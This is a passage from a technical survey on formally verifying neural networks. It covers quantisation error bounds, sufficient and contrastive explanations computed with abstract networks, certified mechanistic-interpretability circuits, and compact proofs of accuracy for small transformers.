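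Another approach is to give the network's code to a general-purpose program verifier, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) does. This avoids the idealised model, but Murray reports that such tools solve few of that paper's benchmark problems, which involve networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

### Storing the network in a few bits

Quantisation makes the rounding much coarser by replacing weights and activations with small integers, often of 8 bits or fewer, to save memory and power. The usual rule, described in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025), divides a value by a step size s, rounds to the nearest integer, adds an offset, and cuts off the result at the ends of the available range. With 8 bits, s = 0.1 and an offset of 10, the value 3.75 becomes 48, which stands for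 3.8. The value 30 is out of range, so it becomes 255, which stands for 24.5. Rounding changes a value by at most s/2, but the error from the cut-off has no such limit.

*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) shows that quantisation can remove or add robustness, and that more bits don't always bring the network closer to the original. In part of the paper's example network, an input a passes through three steps: halve it, subtract the result from 1, and multiply by 1.5. For a = 1.5, the exact values are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.375. With three binary places, every value is exact. With two, the last value drops to 0.25. With one, 0.75 drops to 0.5 at the first step, and the final value is 0.5. If the decision threshold is 0.3, the versions with one and three places give the same decision as the exact network, but the version with two places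 doesn't.

They also compared robustness on an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons, allowing each pixel to change by one or two grey levels out of 255. The percentages are based on 244 test images.

| Bits | Robust over the reals, not when quantised | Robust when quantised, not over the reals |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

At 6 bits, the quantised network's ordinary accuracy was only 73.4%, so the 25% probably consists mostly of images that it misclassifies without any attack. At 10 bits, each kind of disagreement occurs on one image.

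Lower precision can also change the difference between a network's outputs for two inputs. In a network that predicts students' maths scores, the largest gap between the predicted scores of two students who differed only in gender was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits. The average test error hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy check would have missed the increase.

### Carrying a guarantee across quantisation

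The margin argument also works here, with a larger error. Suppose the running example rounds its inputs to multiples of 1/15, which takes 4 bits, and computes everything else exactly. The input (0.57, 0.09) becomes (9/15, 1/15), which raises the output from 0.48 to about 0.53 and changes the class from "same" to "different". But each input moves by at most 1/30, so the output moves by at most 1/15, about 0.067. This is less than the margin of 0.1 on the region [0, 0.4] × [0, 0.4], so the 4-bit network classifies every input there as "same". With 3 bits and steps of 1/7, the error can reach 0.14 and the argument fails, although the property still holds because the largest possible output in the region is 3/7.

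If each of a network's class scores may be off by τ, the gap between two of them can change by up to 2τ. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proves the corresponding rule for networks with deleted weights. The original network is robust if the smaller network's margin stays above 2τ throughout the region, and not robust if that margin falls to −2τ or below anywhere in it. The proof needs only the bound τ, so the rule also applies to quantisation, in either direction.

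Finding a small enough τ is difficult. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, analyse the original and quantised versions of ACAS Xu networks separately and subtract the results. When inputs could vary by 0.012, their more precise method took about 0.1 seconds and bounded the quantisation error to an interval with an average width of 1.4. When inputs could vary by 0.102, the average width was 706. The symbolic analysis in an earlier tool, QEBVerif, gave widths of 8.5 and 435. For an input variation of 0.074, the new method's widths were almost the same whether the networks were quantised to 6, 8 or 10 bits. This suggests that most of the width comes from analysing the networks separately, which loses track of how their values vary together, rather than from quantisation.

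Verifying the quantised network directly needs no margin. Integer addition is exact in any order as long as the hardware reserves enough bits, so the verifier can model the program exactly. But it takes longer. The solver that Giacobbe and colleagues used took a median of 18 minutes per image at 6 bits and almost 9 hours at 10 bits. One reason is that a quantised ReLU is a step function with up to 256 levels at 8 bits, while an ordinary ReLU has two straight pieces.

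How hard it is in theory to verify a quantised network depends on the property to be proved. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) describes verification as harder for quantised networks than for idealised ones. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) finds that verifying linear requirements, such as one score exceeding another, remains in NP for quantised networks, as it is for real-valued ones. The known harder cases involve requirements on the individual bits of the numbers.

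A system can also check for disagreement as it runs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compute in advance the highest confidence at which a quantised network can disagree with the original on any input. If the quantised network's confidence is above that level, the system accepts its answer. Otherwise it reruns the input with more bits. This guarantees that the answer matches the original network's class for every input, and in their tests it took 3.8 times less computation than running the original each time. Ordinary quantisation reduced computation by a further factor of 1.4 but gave no guarantee. Their analysis models the original with real numbers, so the guarantee extends to its floating-point version only with a margin for rounding error.

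## Which input features suffice for a decision, at each level of abstraction

To test whether some input features are enough for a decision, a verifier can hold them at their current values, let the others vary, and check whether the class can still change. If it can't, the fixed features are called a sufficient explanation, or an abductive explanation. This shows which parts of the input the decision depends on, which a robustness proof over a whole region of inputs does not. The explanation is a list of features, such as pixels in an image, whereas the explanations that Kolárik and colleagues extract from neuron states are logical formulas.

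### Sufficient and minimal explanations

Let x be an input that the network f puts in class t, and let ε be a radius. A set S of features is a sufficient explanation if

for every input x′ within ε of x that agrees with x on S, f puts x′ in class t

Early definitions had no radius, so the free features could take any value. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) added the radius, which lets ordinary robustness verifiers compute these explanations.

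The set of all features is always sufficient, so the interesting sets are the minimal ones, which stop being sufficient if any single feature is dropped. Adding features to a sufficient set leaves fewer inputs to check, so the larger set is sufficient too. So if no single feature can be dropped from a sufficient set without making it insufficient, no group of features can be either.

A greedy search finds a minimal explanation in one pass, just as the method Coarsen finds a minimal activation pattern. It starts with all the features and tests each in turn, dropping it if the verifier can prove that the remaining features are still sufficient.

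In the running example, take the input (1, 0), where y is 1 and the class is "different", and let each input change by up to 0.3. If neither input is fixed, x1 can fall to 0.7 while x2 rises to 0.3. Then y is 0.4 and the class is "same". Fixing either input keeps y at 0.7 or more. So there are two minimal explanations, {x1} and {x2}. The greedy search returns {x2} if it tries to drop x1 first, and {x1} if it tries x2 first. A reader who sees only {x2} might wrongly conclude that x1 doesn't matter.

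Which inputs suffice also depends on the radius. When the radius is below 0.25, y stays above 0.5 however the inputs vary within it, so the empty set is sufficient. When the radius is 0.5 or more, both inputs have to be fixed.

A minimal explanation can be much larger than the smallest one. Finding the smallest is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for general networks, according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), so computer scientists believe it is harder than verification. The same paper shows that the problem becomes tractable for some additive models whose features interact only in small groups. *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) approximates the smallest explanation with two searches. One shrinks an explanation to get an upper bound on the smallest size, and the other collects single features and pairs that can flip the decision to get a lower bound.

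### Sufficiency and minimality transfer in opposite directions

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, ask what happens to these explanations when a smaller abstract network replaces the original. Let f′ be a coarse abstract network and f″ a more refined one, so that f(x′) lies in f″(x′), and f″(x′) lies inside f′(x′), for every input x′ under consideration. A set S is sufficient for an abstract network if, for every permitted x′, the lowest possible score for class t is above the highest possible score for each other class. (The published definition also allows the two to be equal, but in a tie the original network might choose the other class.)

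By the transfer rule, features that are sufficient for f′ are also sufficient for f″ and f. If class t has the highest score throughout f′(x′), it also has the highest score throughout the subset f″(x′) and at the point f(x′) within it. A search that continues on f″ from an explanation found on f′ can therefore remove features without ever needing to add any.

Minimality carries over in the opposite direction, from f to f″ to f′, provided that S is sufficient for all three networks. Suppose S is minimal for f. If a feature could be dropped from S and the remaining set were still sufficient for f″, that set would also be sufficient for f by the first result, which contradicts the minimality of S for f. So S is minimal for f″, and by the same argument it is minimal for f′.

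The directions differ because sufficiency is a universal property, while minimality also requires that, for each feature, some input changes the class once that feature is free. An input that violates sufficiency in the original network also does so in every over-approximation, but a violation in the abstract network may be spurious.

Suppose an abstract version of the running example returns the true output plus or minus 0.25. At (1, 0) with radius 0.3, fixing one input keeps the true output at 0.7 or more, but the abstract output can fall to 0.45. Neither {x1} nor {x2} is sufficient for the abstract network, so its only minimal explanation is {x1, x2}, which isn't minimal for the original. If refinement reduces the error to 0.1, the abstract output stays at 0.6 or more, and {x1} and {x2} become sufficient. They are also minimal, which follows from the second result.

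Both results require the abstract network to be valid for all the inputs being compared. Bassan and colleagues use the interval-bias reduction from CORA, which is valid only for the region it was built for. Freeing one more feature enlarges that region, so an abstract network built for S can't be used to test S without that feature.

### Starting each test on a small network

The algorithm of Bassan and colleagues therefore builds a new network for each test. It goes through the features as the greedy search does, starting with those to which the output is least sensitive:

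1. Build a reduced network for the region in which the next feature is free as well. The first one keeps 10% of the neurons.
2. If the reduced network proves that the class can't change, drop the feature.
3. If it doesn't, run the counterexample through the original network. If the class changes there, keep the feature.
4. If the counterexample is spurious, restore another 10% of the neurons and repeat from step 2.

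Dropping features makes the later tests harder, so each new test can start at the network size where the last proof succeeded. If every test eventually gets a definite answer, the algorithm makes the same decision about each feature as a greedy search on the original network, so it returns the same minimal explanation. In practice, CORA computes bounds on the outputs, and these can be inconclusive even for the full network, so the algorithm may keep unnecessary features.

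A toy network with three inputs, three hidden neurons and two class scores illustrates the idea. For the input (0, 1, 1), the scores are 15 and 46, so the network predicts class 2. Free inputs can take any value from 0 to 1.

| Fixed features | Network | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 | Proved sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | all three neurons merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | yes |
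| 3 | all three neurons merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | no |
| 3 | first two neurons merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | yes |

Feature 3 alone is sufficient for the refined network, and therefore for the original, but the coarsest network can't show this.

This example simplifies the merging. The merged neuron gets a single range that covers the ranges of all the neurons it replaces, and its outgoing weights are the sums of theirs. With only feature 3 fixed, the shared range is 1 to 7 and the weights to class 1 add up to 4, which gives 4 to 28. Bassan and colleagues note that this method isn't sound in general. It works here because no weight is negative. If two neurons with the range [0, 1] had outgoing weights of 1 and −1, the merged weight would be 0 and the merged neuron would contribute nothing, although the original two could contribute anything from −1 to 1. The real algorithm avoids this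 problem by using CORA's interval biases.

### How much time abstraction saves

Bassan and colleagues compared their algorithm with the greedy search on the original network, using CORA for both. They tested a fully connected network on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of traffic sign images. The last two rows come from runs with a time limit.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
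|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Average time, original network | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Average time, with abstraction | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Time saved | 41% | 36% | 56% |
| Pixels in the image | 784 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Time limit | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Pixels in the explanation, original network | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Pixels in the explanation, with abstraction | 204 | 308 | 231 |

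The explanations in the last row are smaller because the search is faster. Pixels that a search hasn't reached still count as part of the explanation, so the slower search returns a larger set when time runs out. With no time limit and definite answers, both searches would return the same explanations.

Queries on small networks finish quickly but free fewer pixels than queries on large networks, which can run out of time. The full algorithm moves between sizes, and on MNIST its explanations had 204 pixels. Holding the size constant gave larger explanations, with 507 pixels at 10% of the neurons, 286 at 50% and 373 at 90%. On CIFAR-10, moving between sizes helped very little, since a constant 90% gave 311 pixels and the full algorithm gave 308.

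The saving was also small on the safeNLP language benchmark, where the average time fell from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds and the explanations stayed the same size. Bassan and colleagues attribute this to the network's small number of nonlinear activations.

Other choices also affect the size of an explanation. In a separate MNIST test, explanations averaged 153 pixels when the search began with the least sensitive pixels, and 231 when it took pixels in the order they appear in the image. Raising the radius from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average from 59 to 219 pixels. Saying that a decision "depends on 153 pixels" therefore means little without giving the radius and the search order.

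They also checked explanations from two methods that use sampling instead of proof. Anchors produced sufficient explanations for 25% of the images on MNIST, 3% on CIFAR-10 and 17% on GTSRB. The figures for SIS were 22%, 0% and 6%. Neither method is designed to give a worst-case guarantee. Anchors, from *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), requires only that the decision hold with high probability. SIS, from *What made you do this?* (2018), replaces the other features with average values and checks that the score stays above a threshold. An explanation can pass either test even if a rare combination of the pixels outside it changes the class. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but SIS took 323 seconds on MNIST, longer than the verified method.

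### Features whose change can flip the decision

A sufficient explanation shows why an input received its class, while a contrastive explanation shows why it did not receive another. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features whose change can alter the class while all the others keep their values. If the explanation is restricted to a radius ε around the input, the changes must also stay within ε.

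Changing the features in a set Y can flip the decision exactly when the features outside Y are not sufficient. Every sufficient set must therefore contain at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, since otherwise all the features in that explanation could change and flip the decision. The 2020 paper proves that the minimal sufficient explanations are exactly the minimal sets with this property, and that the same holds with sufficient and contrastive explanations swapped. Huang and Marques-Silva extend the result to explanations with a radius.

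At (1, 0) with radius 0.3, neither input can change the class by itself, but both together can, so the only contrastive explanation is {x1, x2}. The minimal sets that contain at least one of its members are {x1} and {x2}, the two sufficient explanations found earlier. With radius 0.5, either input can change the class by itself, so {x1} and {x2} are both contrastive explanations, and the only minimal sufficient explanation is {x1, x2}.

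The transfer results for contrastive explanations follow from those for sufficient ones, with the directions reversed. In an abstract network, a set of features Y counts as able to flip the decision if fixing every feature outside Y doesn't guarantee class t.

- If Y can flip the decision in the original, it can also do so in every over-approximation. Otherwise the features outside Y would be sufficient for the abstract network, and therefore for the original.
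- The converse fails because the abstract violation may be spurious. With the error of 0.25 used above, x1 seems able to flip the decision alone at radius 0.3, but in the original y never falls below 0.7.
- If Y can flip the decision in both networks and is minimal for the abstract one, it is minimal for the original. If a smaller set could flip the original's decision, it could also flip the abstract network's.

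The third result suggests finding a contrastive explanation on a small network and then running its counterexample through the original. If the class changes there too, the set is a contrastive explanation for the original, and no further search for smaller sets is needed. Checking a minimal sufficient explanation takes more computation, because every feature in it needs a counterexample that works on the original network. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) uses abstraction and refinement to list contrastive explanations within a radius, although this transfer result is not its focus.

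A contrastive explanation shows that some change to its features would change the prediction, but not which change would do so. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) add specific feature values that guarantee a different prediction, which they find by combining a contrastive explanation with a sufficient explanation for the altered input. The guarantee is a universal property, so an over-approximation can prove it.

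Other work changes the features used in the explanation or the alternative classes it considers. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) replaces pixels with concepts and looks for those that a set of correct classifications requires, or whose erasure changes the prediction. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, consider a single dangerous misclassification, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h sign. Their tool, ViTaX, ranks pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between the two classes. It then uses binary search to find how many pixels from the top of the ranking can vary before the verifier can no longer rule out the dangerous class. Binary search works because if a group of pixels can safely vary, so can any subset of it.

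The pixels that ViTaX leaves fixed are sufficient to keep the original class scoring above the one alternative class it checks. Wang and colleagues describe this result as a guarantee that the original class persists, but a third class could still score highest. They mention an optional condition that would rule this out, but don't use it in their experiments.

### Whether a large explanation reflects the network or the abstraction

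When a coarse network yields a large explanation, the features left out of it can all vary at once, within the radius, without changing the class the original network predicts. But a feature may remain in the explanation either because of a real counterexample or because the bounds were too loose or time ran out.

A coarse explanation can even include a feature that has no effect on the network's output. Suppose the running example has a third input x3, currently 0, and two extra neurons that both compute ReLU(x3) and feed y with weights 1 and −1. Their contributions always cancel, but an interval bias that replaces them treats their ranges separately, so freeing x3 by 0.3 adds an error of up to 0.3 in each direction. With x2 fixed and x1 free, this lowers the lower bound on y from 0.7 to 0.4. A search that tries freeing x1, x2 and x3 in that order returns {x2, x3} on the reduced network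 and {x2} on the original.

An abstract network's explanations can also omit a feature that appears in the original network's explanations. Suppose the abstract network's output ranges from y − (1 − x1) to y, so the error grows as x1 moves away from 1. At (1, 0) with radius 0.3, fixing x1 is still sufficient, but fixing x2 isn't, because the lower bound can fall to 0.4. So x2 appears in no minimal sufficient explanation of the abstract network, although {x2} is one for the original. It appears in no contrastive explanation either, since *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) shows that a feature appears in some minimal sufficient explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive explanation.

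This weakens Bassan and colleagues' claim that explanations from successive network sizes give users more insight into the prediction. In one of their examples, the search drops the red border of a traffic sign when the network has only 10% of its neurons, and they take this to suggest that the border isn't very important. But it shows only that the border's pixels were easy to free at that point in the search. In the running example, the search drops whichever input it tries first, although the two inputs play the same role.

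The evidence about the final explanations is better. On GTSRB, 93% of their pixels fell inside the area that human annotators had marked as the sign, compared with 60% for Anchors. This doesn't establish whether readers understand the network better. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested 200 people on explanations that score each feature's importance, and found that more correct explanations did not always help them predict an AI's decisions. That study didn't cover sufficient explanations.

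Running an exact search afterwards can show how much the abstraction enlarges an explanation. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) does this for explanations computed from linear bounds. Its method drops many features at once, which isn't safe if a verifier has only tested them separately. Linear bounds solve this by giving each feature a share of the worst possible loss of margin. A group can be dropped if the sum of its shares fits within the margin. In the running example, at (1, 0), y is 0.5 above the threshold and each input can lower it by 0.3, so either input can be dropped, but not both.

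With many classes, each alternative class has its own margin, and finding the largest group of features that can be dropped without exceeding any margin is NP-hard. In the first round, a greedy choice came within about nine features of the largest group on average. The method then recomputes the bounds and tries to drop more features.

Boumazouza and colleagues stress that the result is minimal only relative to the bounds. They compared it with VeriX+, which searches for minimal explanations with the verifier Marabou:

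| Network | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: time | FAME: pixels | FAME: time | Pixels after an exact search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 14 s | 225 | 9 s | 224 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 57 s | 122 | 6 s | 114 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 56 s | 333 | 5 s | 333 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 185 s | 322 | 7 s | 322 |

The coarse method gave smaller explanations than the exact one on three of the four networks. This is consistent with the transfer results, because the two searches drop features in different orders and a minimal explanation isn't necessarily the smallest. The exact search removed fewer than nine further pixels on average, so little of the explanations' size on these networks is due to the abstraction.

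On larger networks, even the exact search rarely finishes. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) separates the kept pixels into those with a real counterexample and those that the verifier couldn't decide within 60 seconds. The standard greedy search holds an undecided pixel fixed. The paper's alternative leaves it free while testing later pixels, which gives the verifier a larger region in which to find counterexamples. The larger of the paper's two convolutional networks has about 230,000 ReLUs.

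| Network | Standard: pixels kept | Standard: with a counterexample | Standard: time | Alternative: pixels kept | Alternative: with a counterexample | Alternative: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers | 248 | 0 | 2,690 s | 255 | 160 | 613 s |
| CIFAR-10, 3 layers | 461 | 0 | 8,984 s | 462 | 210 | 1,151 s |
| MNIST, 7 layers | 452 | 0 | 14,318 s | 457 | 207 | 4,447 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 731 | 0 | 25,487 s | 733 | 467 | 6,533 s |

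These are averages over ten images for the smaller networks and only three for the larger ones. The standard search found no counterexample for any pixel it kept, so its explanations don't show that the network needs any particular pixel, and their size reflects where the verifier stopped.

The alternative search finds real counterexamples, but they don't prove minimality because they may also change undecided pixels. In a nine-feature example from De Palma and colleagues, the standard search keeps features 6, 7 and 9 and proves that feature 8 can vary. The alternative search can't decide feature 7, leaves it free, and then finds a counterexample for feature 8. It therefore lists feature 8 among the most important features, although the decision doesn't depend on it when features 6, 7 and 9 are fixed.

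## Circuits as explanations, and whether they hold beyond the tested inputs

A circuit lists parts of the network, rather than parts of the input as a sufficient explanation does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability represent a network as a computation graph, whose nodes may be neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads, and look for a small subgraph that produces a given behaviour by itself. To test a candidate circuit, they fix the activations of everything outside it (known as patching), let the circuit compute as usual, and compare the result with the full network's output.

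### What patching puts in place of the missing parts

The fixed value is commonly zero, the component's mean activation over a dataset, or its activation on some other input. In the running example, suppose the circuit is {h1}, so h2 is fixed. For the input (0.9, 0.2), the network outputs 0.7, and so does the circuit with h2 set to zero. The circuit outputs about 0.87 with h2 set to 1/6, its mean over the unit square, and 1.4 with h2 set to its value on the input (0.2, 0.9).

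Whichever value the researcher picks, the circuit returns a single number that may differ from the network's output, so it isn't an over-approximation and the transfer rule doesn't apply to it. CORA's reduced networks contain the true output because they keep each removed neuron's whole range, while patching keeps only one value. A circuit that matches the network on a sample of inputs may therefore not match it on every input in a region.

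### Certifying a circuit over a region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to supply the missing guarantee. Let f be the network, and let f_C(z | α) be the output of circuit C on input z when the outside components have the activations α. The circuit is input-robust on a region Z, with tolerance δ, if

for every z in Z, |f_C(z | α) − f(z)| ≤ δ

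for one fixed α, such as all zeros. This brings back the transfer rule, because "the circuit's output, plus or minus δ" now contains the network's output everywhere in Z.

The circuit {h1} with h2 at zero is exact when x1 is at least 0.7 and x2 is at most 0.3, since h2 is always off there. It is also exact at (0.6, 0.5), but moving each input by 0.1 can lead to (0.5, 0.6), where the circuit outputs 0 and the network outputs 0.1. With input changes of up to 0.1, the circuit is therefore input-robust around (0.6, 0.5) only for output tolerances of 0.1 or more.

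Patching robustness keeps the input fixed and varies the patch. It holds if, for each reference input x and every patch α of activations that the components outside the circuit can jointly produce on inputs in a region Z′, f_C(x | α) is within δ of f(x). At (1, 0), the circuit {h1} meets this condition with δ = 0 if the patches come from nearby inputs, where h2 is off. If the patches can come from anywhere in the unit square, h2 can be 1, and the error reaches 1.

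Verifiers normally analyse one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and the circuit into a single network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. This resembles self-composition, except that the two halves are different networks. For patching robustness, the full network runs on an input z from Z′, and extra connections copy its activations from outside the circuit into the circuit, which runs on x. The verifier then compares the circuit's output with f(x), computed in advance. A version with three branches checks both properties at once.

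### How often tested circuits fail

Hadad and colleagues find circuits by applying the greedy search used for sufficient explanations to the network's components, from the last layer to the first. The search drops a component if the remaining circuit still passes a test. In the sampling version, the test compares the circuit with the network on a batch of three images. In the certified version, the verifier α,β-CROWN must prove that the bound holds over a small neighbourhood of each image. Both versions fix the components outside the circuit at zero. TaxiNet, in the last row, is a network that guides aircraft along a runway.

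| Network | Components | Sampling: kept | Sampling: robust | Certified: kept | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The certified circuits are all robust by construction. They are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, but finding each one took 3 to 50 minutes, compared with less than a second for sampling.

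The sampling version is a weak baseline because it tests only the three images and no other points in their neighbourhoods. It also removes components until little of the tolerance is left, so a slight change to the input can push the error over the limit. On MNIST, the sampled circuit was mostly contained in the certified one, which had about four extra neurons.

The certificates are narrower than "100% robust" suggests. Each covers the neighbourhoods of three images, not a whole class. For the image classifiers, it bounds only the correct class's score, so another class could still score higher in the circuit. Hadad and colleagues also tried a different test on MNIST, which required the correct class to stay ahead of the runner-up by half the original margin. Under this easier test, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust, and both kinds of circuit were smaller, averaging 5.2 neurons for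 the sampled ones and 12.0 for the certified ones.

Small circuits are hard to find when they must hold over larger neighbourhoods of inputs. When each MNIST pixel could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, certified circuits kept an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons, and none of the sampled circuits were robust. The verifier had 45 seconds per query, so some of those neurons may remain only because it ran out of time.

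For patching robustness, the comparison is with circuits found by fixing the outside components at zero or at their means:

| Network | Zero: kept | Zero: robust | Mean: kept | Mean: robust | Certified: kept | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| GTSRB | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| MNIST | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 s |
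| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 s |

The CIFAR-10 circuits keep about 65 of 72 filters, so they explain little. The robustness figures for that network exclude the 31% of cases in which the check timed out.

On MNIST, the certified circuits are smaller than the others, probably because their patches come from inputs very close to the image being explained, so patching barely changes the components' values. In the running example, if the patches for (1, 0) come from inputs within 0.01 of it, even a circuit with no components outputs between 0.98 and 1. Hadad and colleagues obtained an empty circuit in one case. A small patching-robust circuit therefore shows that the components outside it vary little over the region, or that their variation hardly matters, but not that they play no part in the decision.

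### Four kinds of minimality

Smaller circuits are easier to understand, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues separate four meanings with a toy network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six components. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. (On such inputs, the running example computes exactly this.)

v1 = x2
v2 = v3 = x1
v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2
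v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0

The output is the XOR of all six, which simplifies to x2 because v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5. Removing a component sets it to 0, and a circuit counts as faithful if it outputs x2 for all four inputs.

| A faithful circuit is | if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | removing at least one of its components breaks it | all six components |
| locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | {v1, v2, v3} |
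| subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | {v2, v4} |
| cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | {v1} |

The full network is only quasi-minimal, because removing v1 breaks it but removing v6 doesn't. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} is not subset-minimal, because removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which is faithful. (Hadad and colleagues give {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} as an example that is quasi-minimal and nothing stricter. But removing any one of those five components changes the output, so that circuit is locally minimal as well.)

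A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in a number of tests that grows logarithmically with the number of components. Repeating the greedy search until a full pass removes nothing gives a locally minimal circuit, but the number of tests can grow quadratically. Neither method guarantees subset-minimality.

### When adding a component breaks a circuit

A single greedy pass finds a subset-minimal sufficient explanation because adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. The corresponding property for circuits is monotonicity, which means that every circuit containing a faithful circuit is also faithful. When monotonicity holds, a single greedy pass also finds a subset-minimal circuit. The XOR network is not monotonic, since {v1} is faithful but {v1, v2}, which outputs x1 ⊕ x2, is not.

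Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds when the faithfulness test requires input and patching robustness together, and two conditions are met:

- The patching region Z′ contains the input region Z.
- The activations reachable on Z′ are closed under concatenation. In other words, if one input in Z′ produces certain activations in some components, and another produces certain activations in others, then some input in Z′ produces all of them at once.

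The idea of the proof is that adding a component to the circuit replaces its patched value with the value it computes on z. Under the two conditions, the test of the smaller circuit already included that value combined with the other patches, so the larger circuit can't produce new outputs.

The running example shows how the second condition can fail. Let the tolerance be 0.1, and let Z and Z′ both consist of two small squares, one with x1 ≥ 0.95 and x2 ≤ 0.05, and the other with the inputs swapped. The network's output is between 0.9 and 1 on both squares.

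1. The empty circuit takes h1 and h2 from the same input in Z′, so it outputs between 0.9 and 1 and passes.
2. The circuit {h1} can compute h1 = 1 from (1, 0) and receive h2 = 1 from (0, 1). It then outputs 2 where the network outputs 1, so it fails.
3. The full network passes.

The values h1 = 1 and h2 = 1 each occur, but never together, so combining them creates a state that no input reaches.

In an ordinary layered network, this condition fails if any component after the first layer varies over Z′. The first layer's activations determine all the later ones, so first-layer values from one input can occur with a later value from another input only if both inputs give the same later value. The networks in these experiments have components in several layers, so the theorem doesn't establish that their greedy circuits are subset-minimal. They may still be subset-minimal, because the condition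 is sufficient but not necessary.

Monotonicity would hold if each component outside the circuit could independently take any value in the range that interval arithmetic gives it for the region. That range contains every value the component can compute, so adding the component to the circuit can only narrow the set of outputs. CORA's interval biases behave this way. On the two squares, h1 and h2 would each range over [0, 1], so the empty circuit could output anything from 0 to 2 and would fail the test. However, the test also covers impossible states, which may force the search to keep more components.

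Monotonicity also supports a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues define a blocking set as a group of components whose removal breaks every circuit. A faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, just as a sufficient explanation must contain a feature from each contrastive explanation. They searched an MNIST network for blocking sets of up to three neurons and computed the smallest set that includes a member of each. None of the circuits they found was smaller than this set, and some were the same size.

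Without monotonicity, the bound can be badly wrong, because the search tests removals only from the full network. In the XOR example, removing any one of v1 to v5 breaks the full network. The method would therefore give a lower bound of five components for any faithful circuit, although {v1} alone is faithful.

### Turning an explanation into a proof about accuracy

A researcher can assume that the unexplained parts of a network take the worst possible value, instead of fixing them at a convenient one. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this assumption to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy over all its inputs. These bounds hold whatever the unexplained parts do, so they apply to the original network, unlike scores measured with zero or mean patching.

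"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head, which weights the numbers in the sequence and passes on information from them. The paper reports that the weight grows about 3.4-fold each time a number increases by 1, and that the head copies the numbers it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

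The more of this explanation a proof uses, the fewer cases it has to check, but the looser its bound tends to be:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the calculation separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without an averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

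Running the network on every sequence gives its exact accuracy. The proof in the second row needs about four million times less computation, and the accuracy it can guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. It uses a convexity argument to show that if the network is right on certain simpler sequences, it is also right on the sequence they came from.

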